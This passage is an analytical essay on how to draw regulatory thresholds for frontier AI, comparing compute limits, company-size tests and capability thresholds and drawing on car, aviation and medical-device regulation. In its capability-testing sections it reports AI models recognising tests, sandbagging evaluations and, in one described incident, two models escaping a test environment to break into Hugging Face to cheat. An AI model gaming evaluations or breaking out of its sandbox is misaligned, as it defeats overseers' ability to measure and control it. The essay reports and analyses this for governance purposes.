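The simplest way to fix a compute threshold that misses capable models is to lower it. Anthropic called 10^26 operations a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has asked for 10^25. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would also apply the rules only to companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta as the companies the rules would cover.

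David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objects that the lower threshold would cover too many companies. In October 2026 he wrote that a safety bill drafted by Anthropic and circulating in Congress "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", in a post reproduced by 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He later added that large laboratories can afford compliance more easily than small rivals, so the rule could protect the incumbents it regulates.

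The objection is strong against a threshold based on compute alone. At the prices assumed earlier, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million, which a well-funded startup can afford. The objection is weaker against the June proposal, because a startup with a $14 million model would also have to meet one of the size tests to be covered. Sacks's "eventually" still has some force, since a company with $20 million in AI revenue that triples every year would pass $500 million in just under three years.

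The dispute also depends on how much compute frontier models use. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold, but gives no source for the figure. McCandlish's disclosure came four days after the remarks the article reports. Some developers may well use 10^27 FLOP, but an efficient model of similar ability can use less than ten times the threshold.

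Some European experts, Erben and colleagues, have instead proposed raising the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, with periodic review, because frontier training runs have grown so much since the EU chose the figure (cited in Ansari's paper on hardware). Raising the threshold makes sense if the aim is to limit the number of regulated models, but after the Anthropic disclosure it seems a poor way to find the dangerous ones. By the lifetime formula, even the lower threshold would stay valid for only a limited time.

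### A line that moves with the frontier

A relative threshold doesn't require anyone to keep choosing new numbers. The law could cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest run to date, so that the line rises whenever somebody trains a larger model. Kumar and Manning's median forecast for this rule is 14 to 16 newly covered models a year from 2025 to 2028, while the number above a fixed line keeps growing. A regulator with a small staff could plan for that many models.

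The number of covered models stays steady because older models fall below the threshold as the largest training run grows. If the largest run is 4 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold is a tenth of that, 4 × 10^25, and the rule covers a new model trained with 10^26. If the largest run grows fourfold each year, after two years it is 6.4 × 10^27 and the threshold is 6.4 × 10^26. A developer could then release a new model trained with 10^26 without any special duties, even though better methods would probably make it more capable than the one the rule covered two years earlier.

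Whether that is acceptable depends on the danger. By then, programmers may have fixed the software flaws that an older model could find, and defenders will have stronger models. It is much harder to argue that help with making a biological weapon becomes safe because a newer model gives better help. California's legislators recognised this problem in the findings of SB 53, writing that models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need further legislation (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025).

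A relative compute threshold also favours developers who train more efficiently, even when their models are equally capable. If one company trains a model with 10^27 FLOP, the threshold moves to 10^26 FLOP, and a rival that trains an equally capable model with less than that falls below it. The rival may not know where the threshold is, because it depends on a compute total that the first company keeps secret.

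The EU's definition of high-impact capabilities is also relative, but it compares what models can do, so it would cover the efficient rival if somebody measured its capabilities. It has the same problem with older models. As the frontier advances, more developers can rebut the presumption by showing that their models are less capable than the latest ones, even if those models are as dangerous as they ever were. The Center for Data Innovation favours a definition that keeps the regulated group relatively small but is tied to capabilities relevant to the risks. These aims conflict once a dangerous capability becomes common.

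### Regulating the developer

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that a characteristic of the company, such as its spending on AI research and development, should trigger regulation. Many of the risks at a frontier developer involve company-wide practices, including how it protects its models from theft and how its staff use them before release. A company-wide duty covers these practices without requiring a new decision about each model.

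An entity-based criterion also stays valid longer as algorithms improve. If a company finds a way to train the same model with a tenth of the compute, the model may fall below a compute threshold, but the company will be no smaller. A $500 million revenue test would still cover Anthropic however little compute its next model used.

The size tests in use reflect some bargaining as well as evidence about risk. The California State Assembly records that legislators raised SB 53's revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns, and also removed models below the compute threshold from the bill. Anthropic had earlier suggested a threshold of about $100 million in revenue, or about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending, in *The need for transparency in frontier AI*. It now asks for a revenue threshold of $500 million.

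Revenue is easy to measure because companies already keep audited accounts, but a revenue test takes effect late. SB 53 uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a company whose sales pass $500 million in 2026 becomes a large developer only in 2027. A company that keeps its best model for internal use may earn little from it for even longer. Research spending usually comes before the model exists, but a company has more freedom to decide which salaries and chips count as AI research. A company could also try to stay under a threshold by splitting into smaller ones, which SB 53 guards against by including affiliates' revenue.

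The greatest weakness of a size test is that it misses a small developer with a dangerous model. Suppose a capability costs $140 million in compute today and the compute needed falls tenfold a year. After two years it costs $1.4 million, even if chips become no cheaper. If the compute needed falls threefold a year instead, it costs about $16 million. In either case, a company far below every proposed size threshold could pay for it. SB 53's findings list smaller companies and models behind the frontier as possible future sources of catastrophic risk.

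Size tests can also wrongly cover large companies whose AI work has nothing to do with frontier models. A carmaker, for example, might spend more than $1 billion a year on driving software. Requiring developers to meet both a size test and a compute threshold would exclude the carmaker if its models stay below the threshold, but it would also exclude some developers of powerful models. Anthropic's proposal, which requires both, leaves out a small company with a powerful model, as well as a large company whose very efficient model uses too little compute to reach the threshold.

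SB 53's lighter duties depend on compute alone, so they can apply to small companies too. California may go further. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes a state report that recommends baseline standards for all AI companies, which would make a developer's size matter less for the most basic protections.

### Compute as a first filter

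Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of these criticisms but argue that compute can still serve as a first filter, followed by fuller assessments. Ansari takes this view in *Beyond Training*, which describes compute as useful for pre-screening models but insufficient as a system of regulation. Pre-screening helps because a regulator cannot test every model.

If compute is only a filter, missing a dangerous model is much worse than flagging a harmless one, because the missed model is never checked, while the harmless model's developer can show that it is harmless after an unnecessary check. The line should therefore be low enough that few dangerous models fall below it, and the first duty above it should be light enough that applying it to 100 or 300 models is tolerable.

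By this standard, the EU's arrangement is better than California's. Its threshold is lower, developers can contest the result, and the Commission can add a model that falls below it. California's definition has no such correction, and some models that advanced the frontier already fall below its 10^26 threshold. The filter defence is a good argument for keeping a compute threshold, but not for keeping it at 10^26.

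The table compares the main options. The lifetimes for the fixed thresholds assume that a capability first needs 10^27 FLOP and that this requirement falls 3-fold to 60-fold each year. The lifetimes are shorter for any capability that first appears in a smaller run.

| Criterion | Cost to measure | Expected lifetime | Ease of avoidance | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP | Low for the developer, high for an outside checker | 7 months to 2.1 years | Easy, through efficient training, reuse of models or more inference | Misses efficient frontier models |
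| Fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP | The same | 1.1 to 4.2 years | Harder, but by the same methods | Covers many ordinary models at first and misses dangerous ones later |
| Relative threshold based on compute | Higher, because it depends on rivals' secret totals | Long for keeping the number of models steady, short for any fixed danger | Easy for an efficient developer | Releases older models that are still dangerous |
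| Annual revenue of the developer | Low, from audited accounts | Several years, though growth and inflation bring in more companies | Moderate, by delaying sales or using a model only internally | Misses small developers and companies with little revenue yet |
| Research spending of the developer | Moderate, because companies must agree on what counts | Several years, with the same drift | Moderate, by reclassifying spending | Misses small developers and covers large firms with unrelated AI work |
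| 10^25 FLOP combined with a size test | Moderate | No longer than that of the compute threshold | Possible by staying below either test | Misses small developers and very efficient models |

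## Drawing the line by what a system can do

A capability threshold is a specified ability that triggers duties once a model has it. Because it doesn't depend on compute or company size, it can cover the efficient models and small developers that tests based on those measures miss. It is difficult to apply because it requires finding out what a model can do.

Companies have more practice than legislators at drawing lines by capability. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the safety frameworks that twelve developers had published by December 2025. Nine of the twelve used capability thresholds, most commonly for help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research.

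### From a harm to a pass mark

The cybersecurity threshold in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) makes a good worked example, because a model reached its highest level in 2026.

The drafter starts with the outcome to prevent. OpenAI focuses on "severe harm", which it defines as an outcome that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. In cybersecurity, such harm might come from someone breaking into military or industrial systems. California's SB 53 sets a much lower threshold for catastrophic risk, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident. A legislature that adopted OpenAI's definition would leave out harms that cost a hundred times California's dollar threshold.

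The next step is to describe the ability that would make the outcome likely, which OpenAI does at two levels. A model is "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by carrying out whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets. It is "Critical" if, without human help, it can find and exploit zero-day flaws (flaws the software's makers don't know about) of every severity in many well-protected critical systems. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

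The developer then chooses tests. OpenAI runs automated tests on every model its framework covers and can add slower "deep dives", such as attacks by human experts or studies by outside organisations. Testers try to match what a determined attacker could get out of the model by using its strongest settings, a version that almost never refuses, and the best available software for letting it take actions.

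Before testing, OpenAI decides what score on each automated test would indicate that a model may have crossed a capability threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, weighs all the evidence, not just the scores, and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's top leadership can accept or reject.

Finally, the developer attaches safeguards to each level. A model rated High needs protection against theft and misuse before release. For a model rated Critical, the requirements start during development, and OpenAI must halt further work until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the document, noted that the company had not yet worked out what those would be.

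### Capability in European and Californian law

Article 3(64) of the EU AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". This definition has no number to update as models improve. But unlike OpenAI's threshold, it doesn't specify a harm or a particular ability, so it gives little guidance on how to classify a model that matches the leading models at translation but trails them at hacking.

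The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU AI Act. Developers who sign it must define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, based on what a model can do. At least one tier must lie beyond what the model has already reached, so a developer whose model reaches the top tier has to define a further one. OpenAI's framework has no such requirement and no level above Critical.

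The Code still lets developers decide what each tier contains. A company could comply by setting its top tier so high that no model would reach it for years. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) warn that this much developer discretion, together with industry's role in writing standards, could weaken the Act's constraints on AI agents.

SB 53 takes a similar approach. The legislature set the compute and revenue tests itself, but it requires large developers only to publish how they define and assess their own capability thresholds. Two companies can therefore comply while drawing quite different lines. In the frameworks that METR quotes, Microsoft rates a model Critical if it significantly lowers the barriers to a low-skilled person building and using a known biological weapon. OpenAI rates a model High if it gives a "novice" meaningful help with a known weapon,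 and development can continue at that level. The two descriptions don't match exactly, because OpenAI's novice has some basic technical training, but a regulator still could not assume that "Critical" means the same thing at both companies.

### Why an ability outlasts a number

Algorithmic progress determines how long a compute threshold lasts, but it has no direct effect on a capability threshold. A threshold defined by the ability to exploit zero-day flaws covers every model with that ability, however little compute its training took, and it doesn't start covering harmless models just because chips get cheaper.

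A capability threshold can also account for changes after training. OpenAI reassesses a distilled model or a minor update if its abilities have grown unexpectedly. OpenAI also reassesses a model when a change in how it is offered, such as letting customers fine-tune it, makes the earlier assessment outdated.

A line drawn by what a system can do needs a fixed point of comparison. OpenAI measures a model's help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021. If it instead compared each model with the best tools on the market at its release, ten successive models could each add a little help without crossing the line, even though the tenth would be far more dangerous than anything available in 2021. Google DeepMind's framework avoids this problem by measuring its models against a world without generative AI.

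However, OpenAI may lower its safeguard requirements if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It must announce the change, judge that overall risk will not meaningfully rise, and stay more protective than the rival.

Some words in a threshold change meaning as the world changes. OpenAI's cyber threshold refers to "hardened" systems, and as defenders use AI to repair their software, a hardened system in 2028 will probably be harder to break into than one in 2025. This keeps the threshold tied to real danger, but it also means that a test built on 2025 software would make later models look more dangerous than they are.

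### Tests that run out

The tests behind a threshold often become outdated sooner than its wording, which may last for years. The best score on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, was about 5 percent when Epoch AI launched it in July 2025. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). A criterion set at 50 percent would have covered no models at launch and the leading ones 14 months later, when the test could no longer distinguish between the strongest models.

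Tests of dangerous abilities have become outdated just as fast. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, builds simulated company networks for models to attack. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended network. On December 1, the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had compromised its hardest network in every completed run, with GPT-6.2 Astra doing so at a median cost of $168 (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, 2026).

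An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded on the hard network. A regulator watching only the success rate would have seen it go from zero to 100 percent without warning. Training compute at least rises by amounts a developer can plan.

The result also has limits as a measure of danger. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. A model that passes this test might still fail against a company whose security staff are monitoring its network.

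How much saturation matters depends on where the line is. If a score of 60 percent indicates a dangerous ability, a model that scores 100 percent has crossed the line, even if the test is saturated. But the same test can't show whether that model has reached some higher level, because every model beyond a certain ability gets full marks. Drafters therefore need tests that remain difficult well above the highest threshold in the rule.

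OpenAI ran into this problem while assessing Astra, which scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). OpenAI was also concerned about contamination, since the flaws or their solutions might have been in Astra's training data. It therefore built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two zero-day flaws during the test. But the new test will have the same contamination problem once later models train on data that includes those 20 flaws.

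A measure without a maximum score would avoid some of this. In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Downes (2026), in a commentary of the same title, notes that OpenAI refers to perplexity as a standard for measuring such progress. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. It has no maximum score, but like training compute it measures danger only indirectly. Downes considers the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

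### How hard the testers try

A low score may mean only that the testers didn't try hard enough. Suppose a model breaks into a test network in 5 percent of attempts. A tester who lets it try once will probably record a failure, while one who lets it try 50 times has a 92 percent chance of seeing at least one success, if the attempts are independent. The two testers could honestly reach opposite conclusions about whether the model can break in.

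Besides the number of attempts, testers decide how long the model may reason, which tools it gets and whether to undo its training to refuse requests. OpenAI treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities, since people keep finding ways to get more out of a finished model. METR found that only seven of the twelve company frameworks include commitments to draw out a model's full abilities.

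A developer that wants to release a model has a reason to stop testing early. A rule can reduce that incentive by setting a minimum number of attempts and a minimum budget, although both will need to change as computation gets cheaper.

### Models that recognise a test

Even thorough testing may give a misleading result if the model behaves differently under test. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release.

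Cheating gives a model a higher score than it deserves, while deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging, lowers the score and may keep the model below a threshold it could cross. OpenAI's framework lets testers respond to sandbagging by either finding a method that overcomes it or assuming a cautious upper limit for what the model could do if it tried. The second option is easier to write into a law, but there is no agreed method for calculating the limit.

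Cheating has already had consequences outside the laboratory. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, reportedly to find information that would help them cheat on an evaluation. OpenAI later built traps from the hardest tasks in that evaluation to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its usual safeguards removed, tried to attack them in 56 percent of the tests that simulated the original environment, while Astra never did.

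OpenAI counts this as evidence that Astra is better aligned, or behaves more as its developers intend. That may be right, but a model that had learned to recognise such traps would get the same score. A regulator would need other evidence to tell which explanation is correct, such as records of what the model does in ordinary use.

### Who decides that a model has crossed

Much of the wording in company thresholds calls for judgement. OpenAI's Critical level refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems" without defining "many", "hardened" or "critical". OpenAI describes expert tests in which Astra found a way to take over a computer through a hardened browser and, separately, to gain full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account. OpenAI concluded from all its evidence that Astra was Critical. Another company could have decided that one browser and one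 operating system were not "many" systems.

OpenAI interpreted its own wording cautiously in this case, and the UK AI Security Institute's December results support the rating. Legislators can't assume every developer will do the same, particularly when caution delays an expensive product.

The people who make the judgement also work for the developer. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, weeks before the decision on Astra. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Either way, a company can reorganise its own assessors whenever it likes, which it could not do with a government testing body.

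### What OpenAI did when a model reached the line

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a model it had not yet released. It paused internal work with Astra wherever that work did not meet new security controls, and began monitoring the model for risky actions wherever it ran as an agent.

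OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) describes a wider slowdown. The company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, its largest planned training run was still on hold, and many Astra experiments were waiting for more secure computing environments. Monitoring added computation equal to roughly 20 percent of the inference compute it covered.

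Astra's possible rating was only one reason for these measures. The two-week pause was OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident, which did not involve Astra. The record therefore can't show how much the company would have paused if a model had reached the threshold and nothing had gone wrong.

OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28. On September 1 it rated Astra Critical, the first model to get that rating, and in the same announcement judged the safeguards sufficient for release. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might mistakenly stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

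It is hard to tell whether OpenAI followed its framework, which required it to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI halted some work and continued the rest under tighter controls. It could argue that the full requirement did not apply between August 7 and September 1, when Astra was only possibly Critical, or that the controls it announced on August 7 met the requirement to specify safeguards.

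OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. It was still rewriting the document on August 18, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Because of the threshold, the company had more than a year to decide what a Critical model would require, and it did much of that work in the last few weeks.

OpenAI also decided what counted as "sufficient" safeguards. In tests designed to trick the model into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other defences may catch the remaining 8.5 percent, but the framework sets no minimum refusal rate, so an outsider can't check whether 91.5 percent was enough.

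The threshold still led OpenAI to delay a valuable product, accept higher costs and tell the public why. The company also began asking for legal duties of the same kind. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that it wants SB 53 to require monitoring and stronger security while a model is still in training or testing. This would address a weakness of any capability threshold that applies only at release, since a model can do harm before then.

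### Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause

Anthropic's framework had also included conditions for halting development, but in February 2026 the company dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. In version 3 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic argued that if one developer paused to build safeguards while less careful rivals went ahead, the world could end up less safe. It also reported that its thresholds had been harder to apply than expected, because tests often could not establish whether a model was dangerous or harmless.

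Critics took the February decision as evidence that Anthropic prioritises competition. In November 2026, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories objected that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it, and the organisers cited the February decision, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

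Anthropic's argument about rivals is partly right, since a pause by one company may achieve little if others reach the same capability months later. But a promise that lapses under competitive pressure doesn't protect the public when protection is most needed. OpenAI's provision for lowering its safeguards after a rival's release has the same weakness, though milder. A law that bound every developer in its jurisdiction would remove much of the reason for both exceptions, though it would not cover developers abroad.

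A law would still face Anthropic's problem with inconclusive tests, so it would have to specify what happens when nobody can tell whether a model has crossed the line.

### Broad principles or detailed rules

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares principles and rules as ways to regulate frontier AI. A principle might require only that frontier systems be "safe and secure", while a rule might require developers to test for dangerous capabilities by a specified protocol. Rules are easier for developers to follow and for regulators to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better but create more uncertainty and cost more to enforce.

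The paper recommends starting mostly with principles, having regulators and outside experts closely monitor how developers apply them, and urgently building up regulators' expertise. It predicts that the law will become more rule-based over time. This advice assumes, among other things, that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, that developers know more than regulators about safety practices, and that developers' incentives differ from the public interest.

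The assumption about incentives has grown stronger since 2024, as both Anthropic and OpenAI have made some of their safeguards depend on what competitors do. Governments have gained some of the expertise that the paper found lacking. The UK AI Security Institute can now run a demanding cyber test of its own, and Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. Legislators have been quicker to adopt principles than to provide the close supervision that the paper recommended alongside them. SB 53, for example, requires large developers to follow their own published thresholds but doesn't require a state agency to approve them.

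Experience with testing complicates the expected move towards rules. Detailed rules make sense once good practice has settled, and some practices may be settling, such as isolating test environments from the internet. Capability tests have not. If a legislature had written ExploitBench into a statute in 2025, the statute would have relied on a test on which the leading model got a perfect score the following year.

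OpenAI has called for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation that can evolve as the technology does". Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence that the risks are acceptable, like those nuclear operators prepare. Developers choose the evidence in a safety case, so it can adapt to new models, but it needs a reviewer with the skill and authority to reject it.

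David Sacks objected to a lower compute threshold on the grounds that compliance costs protect incumbents, and the same objection can be made to such duties. Darren Kimura, head of the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that requirements like those OpenAI wants could create a "moat" around established companies. OpenAI had given California a similar warning a year earlier. An inexpensive first filter, such as a low compute threshold, would spare most small developers the full set of tests.

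### Writing a capability threshold that lasts

Legislators can define the harm and the ability in the law and leave the tests to a separate document that officials can replace quickly. A statute might cover any model that, with tools and computing power a well-funded criminal group could obtain, can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected essential systems without a person directing each step. That definition contains no benchmark or amount of compute, so it would still make sense after today's tests stopped being useful.

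The table divides the parts of a threshold between the two documents.

| In the law | In the testing document |
|---|---|
| The harm, in deaths, injuries or money | Scenarios that could lead to it |
| The ability, and the kind of person who might misuse it | Current tests and target systems |
| A fixed date for comparison, such as the tools available in 2021 | How to measure improvement over those tools |
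| A duty to draw out the model's full ability | Number of attempts, budget, tools and settings |
| Who decides, and what happens in doubtful cases | The score that creates a presumption of crossing |
| The duties that follow | Technical standards for safeguards |

OpenAI's wording of August 7 is a useful template for doubtful cases. The law could impose interim duties, such as tighter security and monitoring, as soon as the developer cannot rule out that a model has the ability. Full duties would follow once an outside assessor confirmed that the model has it. This would also deal with Anthropic's inconclusive tests, because uncertainty would no longer postpone every safeguard.

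The same provision could apply when a model gets nearly full marks on the hardest available test. The law can then presume that the model has the ability being tested until someone builds a harder test. This would sometimes burden a harmless model, but it would give developers a reason to help produce better tests. But the law should give a public body the power to replace the test, because a developer that could do so on its own could choose one that its next model will not trigger.

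## Setting criteria for AI in vehicles, aircraft and medical devices

Regulators of cars, aircraft and medical devices have long experience and know what task each product is meant to do, but they are less used to products whose behaviour the maker can change every few weeks with a software update.

### Design, performance and process rules

A design rule specifies how the maker must build a product. For brakes, it might require two separate hydraulic circuits. A performance rule specifies a result the product must achieve, which might be stopping the car within a certain distance from a certain speed. A process rule specifies how the maker must manage risk. It might require the maker to work out how the brakes could fail, test for each failure and investigate any that happen on the road.

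Design rules go out of date first because they assume the technique that was common when the drafters wrote them. In June 2026, a United Nations forum of vehicle regulators adopted rules for driverless cars. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), the forum also had to amend about ninety older vehicle regulations so that they would work for cars that drive themselves and may have no controls for a driver. A rule that sets a maximum stopping distance, by contrast, can apply whether a person or a computer brakes.

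Performance rules stay valid as long as the test is still a good measure of safety. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that US law requires federal vehicle standards to be specific and objective, so a manufacturer can find out for certain whether a car passes. Such standards suit brakes better than driving, which involves far more situations than a test track can reproduce. Software can also meet a standard only while it is being tested. In 2015, US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during those tests.

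Process rules hold up best when techniques change, because a duty to look for hazards applies to any kind of software. But they give the weakest guarantee, since a company can follow a careful process and still produce a dangerous car. The regulator also needs staff who can tell a good safety argument from a bad one. Regulators of AI products have therefore tended to combine a process rule with a statement of the result they expect.

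### Approving updates before the maker writes them

The maker of a medical device normally needs permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell it, and may need permission again after a significant change. For software that the maker wants to retrain several times a year, this would mean almost constant review. The FDA's answer is the predetermined change control plan, which it reviews together with the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the current guidance, recommends that a plan contain three things:

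- a description of the modifications the maker intends to make
- the methods it will use to develop, validate and release them
- an assessment of their effects.

Suppose a company sells software that flags possible strokes on brain scans. Under its plan, the company might retrain the software on images from more types of scanner. Each new version would have to find at least 95 percent of the strokes in a set of scans that the developers never use for training, without raising more false alarms than before. The assessment would cover, for example, whether better results on one scanner could hide worse results on another. Once the FDA has accepted the plan, the company needs no new submission to release a version that passes. It would have to apply again to make the software find tumours as well.

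The criterion applies to the change, regardless of how many versions the company releases or what training method it uses. The wording of the guidance also had to become less tied to a particular technique. Baumhardt (2025) notes in *Small Change* that the draft covered devices using machine learning, while the final version covers AI more generally.

*FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the guidance also explains which modifications still need a new submission. It gives no figures for how many makers use these plans or how often an update falls outside one. Those figures would matter because the method depends on makers' ability to foresee their updates.

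A badly written plan could also let a device gradually get worse. If the plan allows each version to detect one percentage point fewer strokes than the last, software that starts out detecting 95 percent of strokes could detect only 85 percent after ten updates without violating the plan. Comparing every version with the original prevents this. OpenAI avoids the same problem by judging dangerous abilities against a fixed baseline, the tools of 2021.

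Software that keeps learning after release is harder to fit into a plan. A stroke detector that learned from each hospital's patients would become a slightly different device in every hospital. Before each change took effect, the maker would need to test that hospital's copy on local scans that doctors had already labelled.

In *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems*, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026) divide medical agents into those that assist a clinician, those that carry out parts of a task under a clinician's review, and those that run a whole clinical workflow with little oversight. They find no current system that fully reaches the highest level, and they treat agents that improve themselves in the clinic as an aspiration. But they argue that connecting an agent to a new archive or specialist model often helps it more than further training does for the same effort. A hospital could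 therefore change what an agent does by giving it access to another database, even if the maker modifies nothing. A change plan for an agent should list the tools and data it may use and treat any addition as a modification.

### Aviation's levels of authority

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI by how it shares authority with people. In the agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning, Level 1 systems assist a person, for instance by pointing out nearby traffic to a pilot. Level 2 systems work in a team with a person and can take some actions themselves. Level 3 covers advanced automation, in which the system decides and acts with little or no human involvement. EASA expects more evidence when a system has more authority and when its failure would have worse consequences.

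These levels don't depend on the model's size or design, so they should outlast several generations of software. However, a system's assigned level can be wrong if the crew doesn't supervise it as expected. A pilot who has seen a Level 2 system choose correctly many times may stop checking it, which gives the software more authority than its level suggests. The concept paper gives detailed guidance only for Levels 1 and 2 and for models that stop learning before approval, so it doesn't cover the hardest cases the FDA faces.

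### Careful and competent drivers

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* uses human drivers as its safety standard. It requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and roads safer than they would be without them. The government cannot authorise any vehicle under the Act until Parliament has approved the principles.

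In June 2026, the Department for Transport published a draft in *Automated vehicles* (2026). A careful and competent driver is better than the average one, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The department considered and rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. Britain has no large driverless fleets yet, so a company applying for authorisation could not have driven enough miles there to show that it met the target.

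The draft instead lists ten principles, most of which describe behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, driving predictably and adapting to the weather. An examiner can check these before a car goes on sale. The department assumes that cars which behave like careful and competent drivers will crash as rarely as those drivers do. That could be wrong, since software may drive smoothly for weeks and then misread something no person would. The Act requires the government to report every year on how safely the authorised fleet has driven, which provides a check on this assumption.

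The UN rules also use a competent and careful human driver as the standard. In the draft that Sidley analysed, the maker must run a safety management system that covers the vehicle's whole life and is open to audit. It must also write a safety case showing that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk under the conditions it is meant for, such as the types of road, the weather and the area. Once the vehicles are in use, the maker must monitor them, report dangerous events to the authorities and use what it learns to correct its account of the hazards.

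The draft sets no numerical performance limits and requires no particular technology. Some of its requirements are sweeping, such as that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". The human standard is also open to interpretation. In May 2026 the UK proposed guidance under which each maker would explain how it applies the standard (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, 2026). One maker could compare its car with a model of an ideal driver and another with a list of good behaviours, so two cars could meet the same standard at different levels of safety. China's delegate told the UN working group that China's national rule would add more detailed provisions (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026).

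The UN regulation is not yet in force. A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives the countries in the underlying agreement six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027. The United States is not bound by it, and Sidley thinks the US will almost certainly not adopt the companion text for countries outside that agreement.

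### How many miles are enough

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, showed in *Driving to Safety* (2016) why road testing alone cannot settle the matter before a car goes on sale. American drivers were then involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a driverless fleet had the same rate, r, its chance of driving n miles without a death would be e^(−rn). To be 95 percent confident that the fleet's rate is lower, that chance must be no more than 5 percent, which gives

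n = ln(20) / r = 3.0 / (1.09 × 10^−8) ≈ 275 million miles

A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. The British Act sets a stricter standard than the average driver's safety record, so showing that a fleet meets it would take more miles. If careful and competent drivers have half the average death rate, the fleet would need to drive 550 million miles without a death.

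Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has only now reached distances of this size. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 82 percent fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had, and 95 percent fewer causing serious injury or death. It does not yet report fatal crashes separately because it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result.

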